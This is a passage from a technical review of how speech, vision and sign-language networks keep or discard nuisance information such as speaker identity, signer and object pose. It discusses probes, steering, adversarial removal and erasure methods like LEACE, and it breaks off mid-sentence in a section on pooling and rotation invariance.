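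The results were very different for a version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its last four layers, the properties together explained nearly all the variance, but without the speaker's identity they explained almost none. An ordinary probe could still identify phones from these layers with some success. However, the researchers had fine-tuned this network on the same 100-hour collection of recordings that they used for the encoding probe, so the result describes voices the network had learned to identify. Another version, fine-tuned to identify speakers from a different collection, gave results similar to the original network's on these recordings.

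## What vision networks keep and discard about pose

The direction a cup's handle points doesn't affect whether it is a cup, so a network that only names objects can discard it. A robot reaching for the cup needs that direction. One network often has to serve both purposes, because engineers train a large image network once, freeze it and reuse its representations for many tasks. A layer can in principle keep both the category and the pose, as toy layer B kept the word and the speaker in separate numbers.

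### Collapsing views or separating them

Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015), in *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs*, looked for information about pose in AlexNet using photographs of household objects on a turntable. As an object turns through a full circle, its representations trace a loop in a layer's activation space. A network can make its output independent of the view by shrinking each loop to a point, which destroys that information. It can also keep the loops intact and move them apart, so that a plane separates one category's loops from another's.

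To find out which happens, the researchers trained a linear classifier for the category and a nonlinear regression for the pose at each layer. They tested both on new objects seen from a new camera height. They left out 17 of the 51 categories because the objects in them, such as plain balls, look much the same from every side.

Pose was easiest to estimate from the fourth convolutional layer and slightly harder after that. Category accuracy kept rising until the first fully connected layer, where it reached about 90%. At that layer and the next, the pose score was still about 63%, although AlexNet was never trained on pose labels. The score gives partial credit for near misses, so random guesses can also score well above zero, which makes the 63% hard to judge alone. The last pooling layer, just before the fully connected ones, offered the best compromise between category and pose.

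The loops shrank sharply only at the output layer, which has one score per category. This shrinkage is weak evidence, because the loops' size depends on the scale of the layer's activity. But the loops also occupied fewer directions there and matched a circle less well, and neither measure depends on scale.

Bakry and colleagues then trained the network further to name the turntable objects. At the output, each loop flattened to about one dimension and the pose score fell to just under 50%, but the score rose slightly in the three preceding stages. This training therefore removed pose mainly from the output, and AlexNet's internal layers came closer to separating the loops than to collapsing them.

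### Pose in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists reported in 2016 that an object's position, size and rotation were easier to read from a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the pathway that supports object recognition, than from earlier visual areas. They recorded from monkeys viewing 5,760 images of 64 objects in varied poses against unrelated natural backgrounds. A network trained to categorise photographs showed the same pattern, and its top hidden layer gave the best estimates of every property.

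The difference in images may explain why this result seems to conflict with AlexNet's peak at the fourth convolutional layer. On a turntable, little changes except the object and its rotation, so the pose can be read from the positions of edges in early layers. When the background and the object's position also change, the same edges could have many causes. A later layer that has separated the object from its surroundings may then make the pose easier to read without adding any information about it.

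A follow-up study, *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, compared monkeys trained to recognise objects with untrained ones. It reports that training made position and size easier to read from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, by about 20% for vertical position. Bakry and colleagues saw a similar effect on pose inside AlexNet when they trained it further on categories.

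Separate units may also encode pose and object identity. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* used brain imaging and found responses to orientation from the earliest visual areas to IT. The parts of IT that responded to orientation weren't selective for complex objects, and neither were the orientation-responsive units in the top layers of deep networks. This resembles toy layer B, although orientation preference is a simpler property than an object's three-dimensional pose.

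### Ranking views by their similarity

*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tested 31 trained image networks from ten families without training a probe. It used 125 objects, from toy figures to industrial parts, each with 162 computer-rendered views at known rotations. If a network's representation reflects pose, its representation of a new picture of an object should be most similar to its representations of the rendered views with nearly the same rotation.

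The researchers cropped every picture around the object, so that its position and size varied little, and kept the representations of the patches that showed the object. They matched each patch of the new picture to the most similar patch of a rendered view, dropped matches with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and averaged the remaining similarities. They then ranked the 162 views by this average to get the network's ordering.

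The correct ordering comes from the angle between two rotations. If each rotation is a 3 × 3 matrix R, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the angle and the true similarity are

d = arccos( (tr(RₐᵀR_b) − 1) / 2 ) and s = 1 − d/π.

For two views 60 degrees apart, the trace is 2, so d is π/3 and s is about 0.67. The similarity s is 0.5 for views 90 degrees apart and 0 for opposite views. For a symmetric object, several rotations look the same, and d is the smallest of their angles.

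The main score adds up the true similarities of the five highest-ranked views, giving less weight to lower ranks, and divides by the same sum for the best possible ordering:

score = [ Σ sᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ s*ᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ],

where sᵢ is the true similarity of the view that the network ranks i-th, and s*ᵢ is that of the view that belongs there. Suppose only two views count. If the best two have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the network picks views with 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 0.99/1.40, or about 0.70.

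The average score was 0.91 when the new picture was itself a rendered view, which was excluded from the ranking, and 0.63 when it was a real photograph. The share of top-five views more than 90 degrees from the true pose rose from 8% with rendered views to 44% with photographs. That is still better than chance for an object without symmetry, since two random rotations differ by more than 90 degrees about 82% of the time.

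The high score on rendered views is weak evidence of learning, because almost nothing but rotation changes between those pictures, and even a comparison of raw pixels would tend to favour neighbouring views. The photographs are a harder test because they add clutter, new lighting, sensor noise and objects that partly hide each other. The loss was 31% for objects without symmetry, but only 11% for the most symmetric ones, which have more right answers.

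A layer with a low score may still encode pose. If lighting changes the representation much more than rotation does, the ranking will be poor even though a trained probe might recover the rotation accurately.

Yeasmin and colleagues also moved each view's score towards those of the eight views closest to it in true rotation. This raised the main score by 1.6% on both kinds of picture. They conclude that the networks' errors fit the geometry of pose and are mostly not random. But the experiment can't distinguish structured errors from random ones, because averaging over neighbours also reduces random errors when the true scores vary smoothly with pose. The adjustment made the ranking worse in 25% of cases with real photographs, and in 41% when at least three-quarters of the object was hidden.

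### Depth and size

The researchers measured each network at 20%, 45%, 70% and 100% of its depth. On rendered views, 22 of the 31 networks did best at 45%, and the last layer was almost never the best. On photographs, 18 of the 31 did best at either 70% or 100%, which is only slightly more than the half expected by chance, since those are two of the four depths tested. Still, the shift towards later layers fits the explanation suggested above for the difference between the turntable photographs and the monkey experiments, which is that pose may be best read from deeper layers when other things vary too.

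Larger networks didn't reliably reflect pose better. With photographs, the smallest DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, scored 0.777 with 21 million parameters, while the largest DINOv2 scored 0.771 with 1.1 billion. Yeasmin and colleagues found that the leading DINOv2 and DINOv3 models were statistically indistinguishable, so having about fifty times as many parameters gave no measurable advantage.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two networks come from different generations and were trained on different data. Small DINOv3 models are also trained to imitate a much larger one, whose size may have influenced their representations. But the small DINOv3 also scored higher than the large DINOv3.

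### Image-text, self-supervised and supervised training

Training a network only to name objects does not directly reward it for keeping pose information, but training it on captions might, because pose can help it match phrases such as "seen from behind". Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels. In the DINO family, a student network learns to match a teacher network's output for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image.

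PoseBench gives these average scores for each family's last layer, after the adjustment for neighbouring views:

| Family | Training | Rendered views | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Student and teacher | 0.932 | 0.736 |
| DINOv2 with extra tokens | Student and teacher | 0.926 | 0.726 |
| MAE | Reconstruct hidden patches | 0.925 | 0.713 |
| DINOv3 | Student and teacher | 0.912 | 0.692 |
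| CLIP | Match images to captions | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| DINO | Student and teacher | 0.918 | 0.626 |
| EVA-02 | Reconstruct CLIP features | 0.851 | 0.609 |
| BEiT | Predict codes for hidden patches | 0.867 | 0.577 |
| Supervised ViT | Name the category | 0.841 | 0.571 |
| DeiT III | Name the category | 0.879 | 0.524 |

The two supervised families come last on photographs, and CLIP falls in the middle. But self-supervised families range from 0.577 to 0.736, so training without labels doesn't by itself explain a high score. Yeasmin and colleagues point out that the families also differ in the amount of data, the computing power and the image distortions used in training. The averages also hide differences between objects. One MAE model ranked about thirteenth overall but was the best network for 30 of the 125 objects in photographs.

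Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, used a task that psychologists devised for people. The task is to tell whether two pictures show the same object from two angles or an object and its rotated mirror image. They made 20,000 pairs for each of seven versions of the task, using block figures, strings of characters and tabletop arrangements of fruit. For every layer of each frozen network, they averaged each picture's patch representations and trained a small nonlinear classifier to compare the two averages.

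The supervised ViT performed poorly compared with CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. CLIP did well throughout, especially on text, where DINOv3 nearly matched it. Accuracy usually levelled off in the middle layers and fell towards the last ones. When the block figures could turn freely, only the largest DINOv3 had any success, and only around its eighteenth layer.

Mason and colleagues suggest that supervised training discards the geometry needed for the task. Another possible reason is that the supervised network's training included mirrored pictures with unchanged labels, which encourages a network to treat an object and its mirror image alike. CLIP's training typically didn't include mirrored pictures. Mirroring can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 also trained on mirrored pictures and did better than the supervised network.

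A representation could solve every pair in this task without keeping the pose, if it recorded each figure's exact three-dimensional shape, including whether it is the left-handed or right-handed version. The evidence that networks keep pose comes from a separate analysis, in which the researchers rendered one block figure at small steps through a full turn. In the sixteenth layer of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the representations formed a smooth circle ordered by angle, much like the loops that Bakry and colleagues looked for. The third layer showed no such structure.

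The distinction may help explain why MAE failed the mirror task at every layer but did well in PoseBench. Comparing neighbouring views of a known object needs only local detail, which MAE has to keep to reconstruct hidden patches, but recognising a shape after a large turn needs more. Mason and colleagues also averaged all the patches of a picture, while PoseBench matched them one by one, and averaging may have removed what MAE had stored.

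### Recognising surfaces from new angles

A network can keep information about an object's pose and still recognise its surfaces from a new angle. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested recognition from new angles in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*. They stored the network's representations of image patches showing objects from certain camera angles, along with each patch's correct category. They then labelled patches from other angles by finding the 30 most similar stored patches for each. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over 15 kinds of object and the background.

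| Network | Stored views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° | Stored view at 0° only | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

When only the frontal view was stored, accuracy fell most over the first small changes of angle and then levelled off. Lilova and colleagues defined a breaking point as a drop of at least 10% of the frontal score between consecutive 15-degree steps, and only TIPS had one, at 30 degrees.

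The patches of DINOv2 and DINOv3 therefore reflect the object's rotation closely enough to rank views, yet remain similar enough across views to identify the object. One would expect this if category and pose occupy partly separate directions, though neither experiment measured the directions. CLIP and SigLIP2 both learned from images and text, but their patches differ widely in stability across views, so image-text training alone doesn't determine that stability. The comparison included no network trained only to name objects.

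*Dinocular* (Almukhamedov, Azirar and Blum, 2026) describes current image features as strongly semantic but only weakly geometric, and tries to strengthen the geometry through training. Its networks receive a depth measurement along with the picture. An added objective rewards them for representing the same point on an object similarly from two camera positions. This encourages each point's representation to be invariant to the view, which is different from preserving the object's pose.

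A version trained only with the student-and-teacher objective scored 40.2 for labelling regions and 17.9 for matching points across large changes of view. Adding the new objective, along with images from several views, raised matching to 20.6 but lowered labelling to 31.2. When the researchers also trained the network to fill in hidden patches and randomly withheld some of the depth information, labelling rose to 40.3 and matching to 25.3, so the network could get better at matching without getting worse at recognising categories.

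### Hands and signers

In a hand alphabet, part of the hand's pose identifies the sign, while the signer and the camera angle are nuisance variables. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a small network that recognizes the 38 signs of the Bangla hand alphabet. Its designers rotated training pictures by up to 15 degrees but never mirrored them, because a mirrored sign is not a valid example of the same class.

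The network identified the sign in 96.37% of test pictures when the same 36 people appeared in training and testing. A copy trained on 30 of them identified the sign in 85.18% of pictures of the other six. Two signs that the original network had always identified correctly were among the copy's five worst, so they probably vary from person to person rather than simply resembling other signs. The researchers chose the final version of the copy using other pictures of the same six people, which may have raised its score slightly.

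They attribute the gap to the network recognising familiar signers, but a network that stored nothing about identity could show the same gap if new people formed the signs in unfamiliar ways. Either explanation could also account for the drop that Sarkar and colleagues found with new people.

A probe gives more direct evidence that a network stores the signer's identity. Moryossef, Sant and Jiang (2024), in *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer*, trained a network to recognise 226 signs from the estimated positions of points on the body, face and hands, without the video. Its accuracy was 80.97%. They then froze the network and replaced its last layer with one trained to name the signer. The new layer's accuracy was 80.18%, compared with 3.23% for guessing. The signer's identity could therefore be predicted from weighted sums of the activations in the layer before the output.

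Moryossef and colleagues also tried to remove the signer from the input. Leaving the hands alone, they replaced the person's build with someone else's:

new points = original points − signer's first frame + other person's first frame.

After the recordings were edited to give every signer the same average build, a new layer trained on them still identified the signer 65.34% of the time. Much of the information that identifies a signer must therefore be in the movements or the hands. A sign recogniser trained and tested on the edited recordings was correct only 64.48% of the time. This drop doesn't prove that the original network relied on the signer's build, because the edit may have disturbed the relation between the hands and the body.

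Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Centric Continuous Sign Language Retrieval with Gloss-Guided Boundary-Aware Alignment*, compared a network that uses video with one that uses the three-dimensional motion of a body model. They measured the average cosine similarity between representations of signed sentences:

| Pair of recordings | Video | 3-D motion |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different signers | 0.780 | 0.898 |
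| Different sentences, same signer | 0.414 | 0.045 |
| Different sentences, different signers | 0.365 | 0.004 |

They conclude that the motion representation is less sensitive to the signer. The second row overstates the improvement, because unrelated recordings also became much less similar. Subtracting the third row from the second isolates the effect of sharing a signer, which was 0.049 for video and 0.041 for motion. The effect of sharing a sentence more than doubled, from 0.415 to 0.893. The signer's effect fell from about 12% of the sentence's effect to 5%, mostly because the sentences became more distinct. The networks were also trained differently, so the motion input may not account for the whole change.

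The type of input also seems to affect how well a network preserves the shape of the hand. *Phonological Perception of Sign Language Models* (2026) took two networks trained on American Sign Language and compared their similarities between handshapes with distances computed from the hand's geometry. The correlation was 0.55 for the network that receives joint positions and 0.20 for the one that receives video. For the similarities perceived by human signers, it was 0.53.

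Using joint positions as input doesn't remove the effect of the camera, however. In *The NGT200 Dataset* (2024), a network trained on joint positions from one camera view lost more than half its accuracy when it had to recognise signs from another. Adding views to the training data improved recognition from every angle. In *Towards Multi-View Sign Language Understanding* (2026), performance dropped sharply when the test recordings showed the same signing from 90 degrees to the side instead of from the front. To separate the variety of views from the amount of data, the researchers replaced 40% of the frontal training recordings with recordings from several angles, keeping the total the same. This improved performance on side views.

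## Whether a network uses the nuisance information it stores

Probes can identify the speaker from Whisper's last layer and the signer from the layer just before a sign-language recogniser's output. Neither result shows that the network's answers depend on the person. They do only if a change to the stored variable persists through the later layers and alters the answer. Being able to read a nuisance from a layer therefore doesn't imply that a change to it propagates, and propagation doesn't imply that the network uses it.

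### Identical answers from different representations

A network whose answers never depend on the speaker may still have layers that do. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the condition under which a property of the representation can be inferred from the network's behaviour. The network is split into a part h that computes a representation and a head c that turns the representation into an answer, so the whole network is f(x) = c(h(x)). Many different pairs of h and c give the same f, and the set of all such pairs is called a fibre. The network's behaviour determines a property of the representation exactly when that property is the same for every permitted pair in the fibre. If the property differs between two permitted pairs, we can't tell from f which of them the network uses.

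Such disagreements are easy to construct. Take any extra information q(x), append it to the representation, and give the network a head that ignores it:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c′(u, v) = c(u).

Then c′(h′(x)) = c(h(x)) for every input, so we cannot distinguish the two networks by their answers. But if q changes when the image rotates, h′ is not invariant to rotation, even if h is. Toy layer B is layer A with the speaker appended in this way.

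Sevetlidis applied the construction to trained image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, q was a code for the transformation applied to the picture. A probe's accuracy at identifying the transformation rose from 59.5% to 79.1%, and the distance between representations of original and transformed pictures grew for every transformation reported, but no predictions changed. These results were guaranteed because Sevetlidis added the extra information by hand. They show that correct answers can't rule out unused nuisance information in a layer, but not that ordinary training leaves it there.

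The inference is valid if the head is injective, meaning that different representations always give different outputs. Then f(gx) = f(x) implies h(gx) = h(x). But a head that returns one of ten labels can be injective only if the layer takes at most ten values.

A second experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the label is the type of bird and the unwanted variable is the background, water or land. Five training methods gave networks with similar test accuracy, from 87.7% to 89.0%. The accuracy of probes trained to predict the background varied more, from 82.1% to 89.3%. The network with the lowest probe accuracy scored 55.2% on its worst combination of bird and background, while one of the two with the highest probe accuracy scored 63.1%. These scores varied by roughly 8 to 12 points between training runs, so the order could easily change, but there is no sign that lowering probe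 accuracy made the networks more robust.

### Steering speech recognisers

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, September 2026) tested all three claims on Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Speech recognisers make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. If a layer stores the speaker's group, moving the layer's activity towards that of a group the network transcribes better might reduce the mistakes.

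They first trained linear probes on every layer, using recordings from Common Voice, a public collection whose contributors can state their sex, age and accent. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each group and then averages over the groups. The best layer of each network scored between 0.92 and 0.94 for sex (guessing scores 0.50), between 0.54 and 0.70 for accent (guessing scores about 0.19), and between 0.35 and 0.40 for age (guessing scores about 0.20).

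Next they steered the networks. For a source group S and a target group T, one version of the steering direction v is the average activity for T minus the average for S. Another comes from the weights of a probe that separates the two groups. During transcription, they added this direction to one layer's activity H at every moment of a source speaker's recording:

H ← H + αv/‖v‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. They then measured how many source clips a probe on the next layer assigned to the target group, and how the word error rate changed. Four of the settings gave these results:

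| Network and direction of push | Clips assigned to target group | Change in word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, male to female | 5.5% → 99.9% | −0.24 points |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | −0.44 points |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English speakers | 2.8% → 47.2% | −0.68 points |
| wav2vec 2.0, male to female | 8.1% → 99.9% | +0.12 points |

The largest improvement came with the smallest shift in the probe. It cut errors by less than one percentage point, which was still the largest reduction among the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected for a final run. The gap between the Spanish and English speakers was initially 8.7 points.

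Male-to-female steering stopped having an effect at different stages in the two models. In wav2vec 2.0, the later layers reversed the shift. At the last layer, the probe assigned 40.6% of the steered clips to the target group, compared with 39.7% without steering. The unchanged errors are therefore weak evidence about whether the network would use a change that lasted. In Whisper, the shift lasted to the end of the encoder, the part that processes the sound, where the probe assigned 96.5% of the steered clips to the target group, compared with 5.1% without steering. The decoder, which writes the text, still made almost the same number of mistakes as it did without steering.

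That still doesn't prove that Whisper ignores the direction, because the word error rate counts only the total number of mistakes, and steering can repair some words while damaging others. In one setting it corrected "pad style" to the place name "Padstow", and in another it ran "Berlin work" together into one word. Counting how many words changed would test use more directly.

Probes do not reliably show where a network uses a variable, because the layers with the best probes are not always the best ones to steer. For sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between probe and steering performance across layers was 0.004, with the best probe at layer 9 and the best steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, so probes are sometimes a useful guide.

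The study has several limits. The researchers chose the 22 settings after a wide search and had no untouched test set. Most of the settings were promising, which makes the small improvements less trustworthy but the absence of a large one more convincing. The researchers didn't compare their directions with random pushes of the same size. They also averaged each layer's activity over time, including the silence added to short clips, and then pushed every moment by the same amount. An accent changes some sounds more than others, so one fixed direction may imitate it poorly. The results show that these directions are unreliable controls, but they don't show that the recognisers ignore who is speaking.

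### Probes that learn the variable themselves

A high probe score can mislead even about whether information is readable, because the probe is itself a trained classifier and can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's score could come from memorising. They used ELMo, a language network that computes a representation for each word in a sentence, and probed it for parts of speech such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

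| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call this difference the probe's selectivity, which is distinct from the selectivity of a unit. The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the second could have reached nearly the same score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on random tags to 80.6% and left its real score at 97.2%. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points on real tags, but the linear probe was 5.4 points more selective on the second. The first layer may score higher only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

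A probe for a speaker's sex could likewise learn to recognise each voice and memorise its label. A suitable control would assign each speaker's label by coin flip. Testing on new speakers also prevents the probe from relying on memorised voices. In the steering study, no speaker in the Common Voice recordings appeared in both training and testing, so memorisation of voices can't explain those high scores.

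A control has to target the specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a language model's intermediate states help it solve a task. States early in the chain of reasoning help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position still helps predict the label but nothing else in the state does. The real probes score higher than this control by 0.28 on average in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

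Control tasks rest on the assumption that a representation can't contain the random labels, so any success must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which uses the language model itself as the probe, scored 74.5% on random tags, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by the length of the message needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. A probe that has to memorise a lot needs a longer message, even if it ends up just as accurate.

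### Information that survives an adversary

The opposite error is to conclude that a variable is gone because a classifier failed to find it. Adi and colleagues used adversarial training to discourage a recogniser from keeping information about the speaker. This method seems to include a test of whether it worked, since the information should be gone once the adversary can only guess.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes demographic information from networks that classify tweets. One network predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race from the same representation. The race labels were estimates based on location and dialect. Half the tweets belonged to each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training, the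 adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training, a new classifier reached 59.7%.

Adversarial training removed some of the information, since a new classifier was more accurate, at 64.5%, on a network trained without an adversary. But the adversary's own score didn't show how much remained, probably because the adversary and the network change together. The network can lower that score by moving the information to where the adversary's current weights don't detect it, whereas a new classifier is trained on a network that no longer changes. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap between the adversary's score and a new classifier's, because new classifiers also beat chance on held-out parts of the training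 data. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but none of the variations that Elazar and Goldberg tried eliminated the leak in every setting.

Any claim that adversarial training has made a layer invariant therefore needs a fresh probe after training has finished.

### Erasing a variable and repeating the task

A more direct test of use is to remove the variable from a layer and let the rest of the network continue. Liu and colleagues took only the first of these steps with their speaker directions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, set out the full procedure:

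1. Train a linear probe for the variable, delete the directions it uses, and repeat until new probes do no better than always giving the most common answer.
2. Run the rest of the network on the altered activity and measure its performance on its original task.
3. Delete the same number of random directions and compare the damage.
4. Supply the correct values of the variable as an extra input, retrain the later part of the network, and check whether performance recovers. If it doesn't, the deletion removed other things too.

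They applied it to the final layer of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, in a version of the task where the word was visible in the input and BERT named it correctly 94% of the time. Erasing broad parts of speech lowered this to 61.9%, while random deletions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could also detect whether a word began a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing that property didn't reduce BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%, so BERT didn't need the information in this layer for the task even though the probe could read it there.

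The repeated deletions can also destroy a lot of other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and needed 765 deletions to erase detailed parts of speech. BERT's accuracy fell to 14.6%, but 765 random deletions lowered it to 4.9%, so the fall was no evidence that BERT used the property. They then tried mean projection, which deletes one direction per class, from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. This took 45 deletions and lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while 45 random deletions lowered it only to 93.9%. That is much better evidence that BERT uses the property. LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a variable while changing the activity as little as possible, gave similar results.

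Deleting too little causes a different problem, because the information can remain elsewhere in the layer. Many researchers delete only the single direction that a probe found and treat the effect on the task as a measure of use. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), Jiang gives the example of a layer that stores a variable y twice, as (y, y), and a probe that reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). If the later layers also read the first copy, the network fails, although y is still in the layer. If they read the second copy, nothing changes, although the network depends on y. A new probe trained after the deletion will find the second copy, which shows that the deletion was incomplete.

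Jiang tested this on small networks that read a string of binary digits and reported, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The probed variable was the answer, so a sound test should show that the network uses it. Deleting one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on this task and a similar one. In one network, a new probe was right 98.7% of the time before the deletion and 98.8% after it. When Jiang repeated the deletions up to 100 times, nine of the ten combinations of network and task lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. The same number of random deletions reduced it by at most 4%.

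### False alarms and null results

A large drop in performance can wrongly suggest that the network uses the nuisance information, even if random deletions do little harm. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely partly on features of the main task, even when the nuisance variable's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. This happens if the task features help the probe classify the hardest examples, because using them widens the margin between the classes.

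Suppose a layer stores the word and the speaker as two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the classifier reads only the first. A speaker probe trained on recordings where the two are correlated might use the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Deleting this direction turns (1, 1) into (0.16, −0.12) and (1, −1) into (1.12, −0.84), so the number for the word now depends on the speaker. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 reaches the classifier, it gets about 21% of the words wrong when the two original numbers match and almost none when they differ. Someone looking only at the drop in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used the speaker.

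Null results, where erasure has little effect, are just as easy to over-read. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, applied LEACE to gender in two speech recognisers. They erased it after each layer in turn, from the first to the last, and measured word errors on two collections of recordings:

| Recogniser and recordings | Word errors before | Word errors after |
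|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% |
| wav2vec 2.0, LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% |
| HuBERT, TIMIT | 19.23% | 21.57% |
| HuBERT, LibriSpeech | 2.07% | 2.90% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect of removing gender information as slight in most cases. That is fair for wav2vec 2.0, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech. Without a comparison to random deletions, we can't tell whether its errors increased because HuBERT uses gender information or because alterations in general degrade its performance.

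The result for wav2vec 2.0 is good evidence that its last layers can transcribe speech without linearly readable gender, but not that its early layers can. When the researchers erased gender from the input to an early layer, a nonlinear probe could still detect it in that input, and a linear probe could read it almost perfectly from the layer's output. The early layers therefore still had access to gender. An average over all speakers could also hide a gain for one group and a loss for the other.

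The erasure methods in these tests remove only information that a linear probe can detect. After LEACE had erased gender from a set of word representations, a classifier in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still recovered it with 96.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A network can also use what remains. After 23 deletions in one of Jiang's networks, a new linear probe did no better than chance at predicting whether the count was odd or even, yet the network still answered correctly. It computed those answers from the erased layer, so the variable must have survived there in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

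Erasing the speaker's identity is harder than erasing gender, because there is no fixed list of speakers. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used LEACE to find a 40-dimensional speaker subspace in HuBERT's eleventh layer. Deleting it hid the identities of the 40 people whose recordings they had used to find it, but a new probe could still identify other people. Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Enlarging it to as many as 700 dimensions removed more speaker information, but phone recognition, which had stayed accurate up to about 500 dimensions, then began to get worse. A test that erases speaker identity from HuBERT therefore either leaves some speaker information, which the later layers could use, or damages some of the information about speech sounds, which would raise the word error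 rate whether or not the network uses speaker identity.

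## How units combine to produce an invariance

To explain how a unit becomes invariant to a nuisance variable, researchers trace how units feed into one another. Erasing a variable from a layer can show whether later layers depend on it, but not how the invariance arises. The simplest mechanism is pooling, which designers build into many image networks. The network applies the same detector at many positions and passes on only the largest response.

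Averaging the brightness of single pixels could not separate the strips 1100 and 1010, but pooling over a slightly richer detector can. Suppose the detector adds two neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero, so that it responds only to two bright pixels side by side. On a strip of four pixels whose ends join up, it gives:

| Strip | Responses at the four positions | Maximum |
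|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1010 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1110 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The maximum is the same wherever the bright pair is, and it differs between 1100 and 1010, so the pooled unit is both invariant and selective. But the maximum is also the same for 1100 and 1110, so the unit discards other information as well as position.

Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, give the general reason why pooling works. Suppose a layer f is equivariant in the sense that transforming the image only moves the layer's responses to new positions, so f(gx) = g f(x). Let h be a function that ignores the order of the positions, such as the maximum or the average. Then

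h(f(gx)) = h(g f(x)) = h(f(x)).

A convolutional network applies each detector at every position, so combining the outputs can produce invariance to shifts, but the design doesn't include rotated copies of the detectors. A digit classifier in *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) gets them by applying the same three convolutional layers to the picture at all four quarter turns. Averaging the four sets of activations lowered a score for rotation content in the third layer from 0.096 to −0.009, while the score for digit content changed little, from 0.041 to 0.047.

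### Objects that turn in depth

Pooling doesn't automatically make a network invariant to an object's rotation in three dimensions. Two cars can have the same front but different lengths, so no fixed rearrangement of weights can turn a front-view detector into the matching side-view detector for every car.

Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning*, put this in terms of groups. Rotations of a solid object form a group, but the changes they cause in its flat image do not, except approximately when the rotations are small. Their model of face recognition in the macaque brain therefore stores several views of some familiar faces and pools over those. The pooled response for familiar face k is

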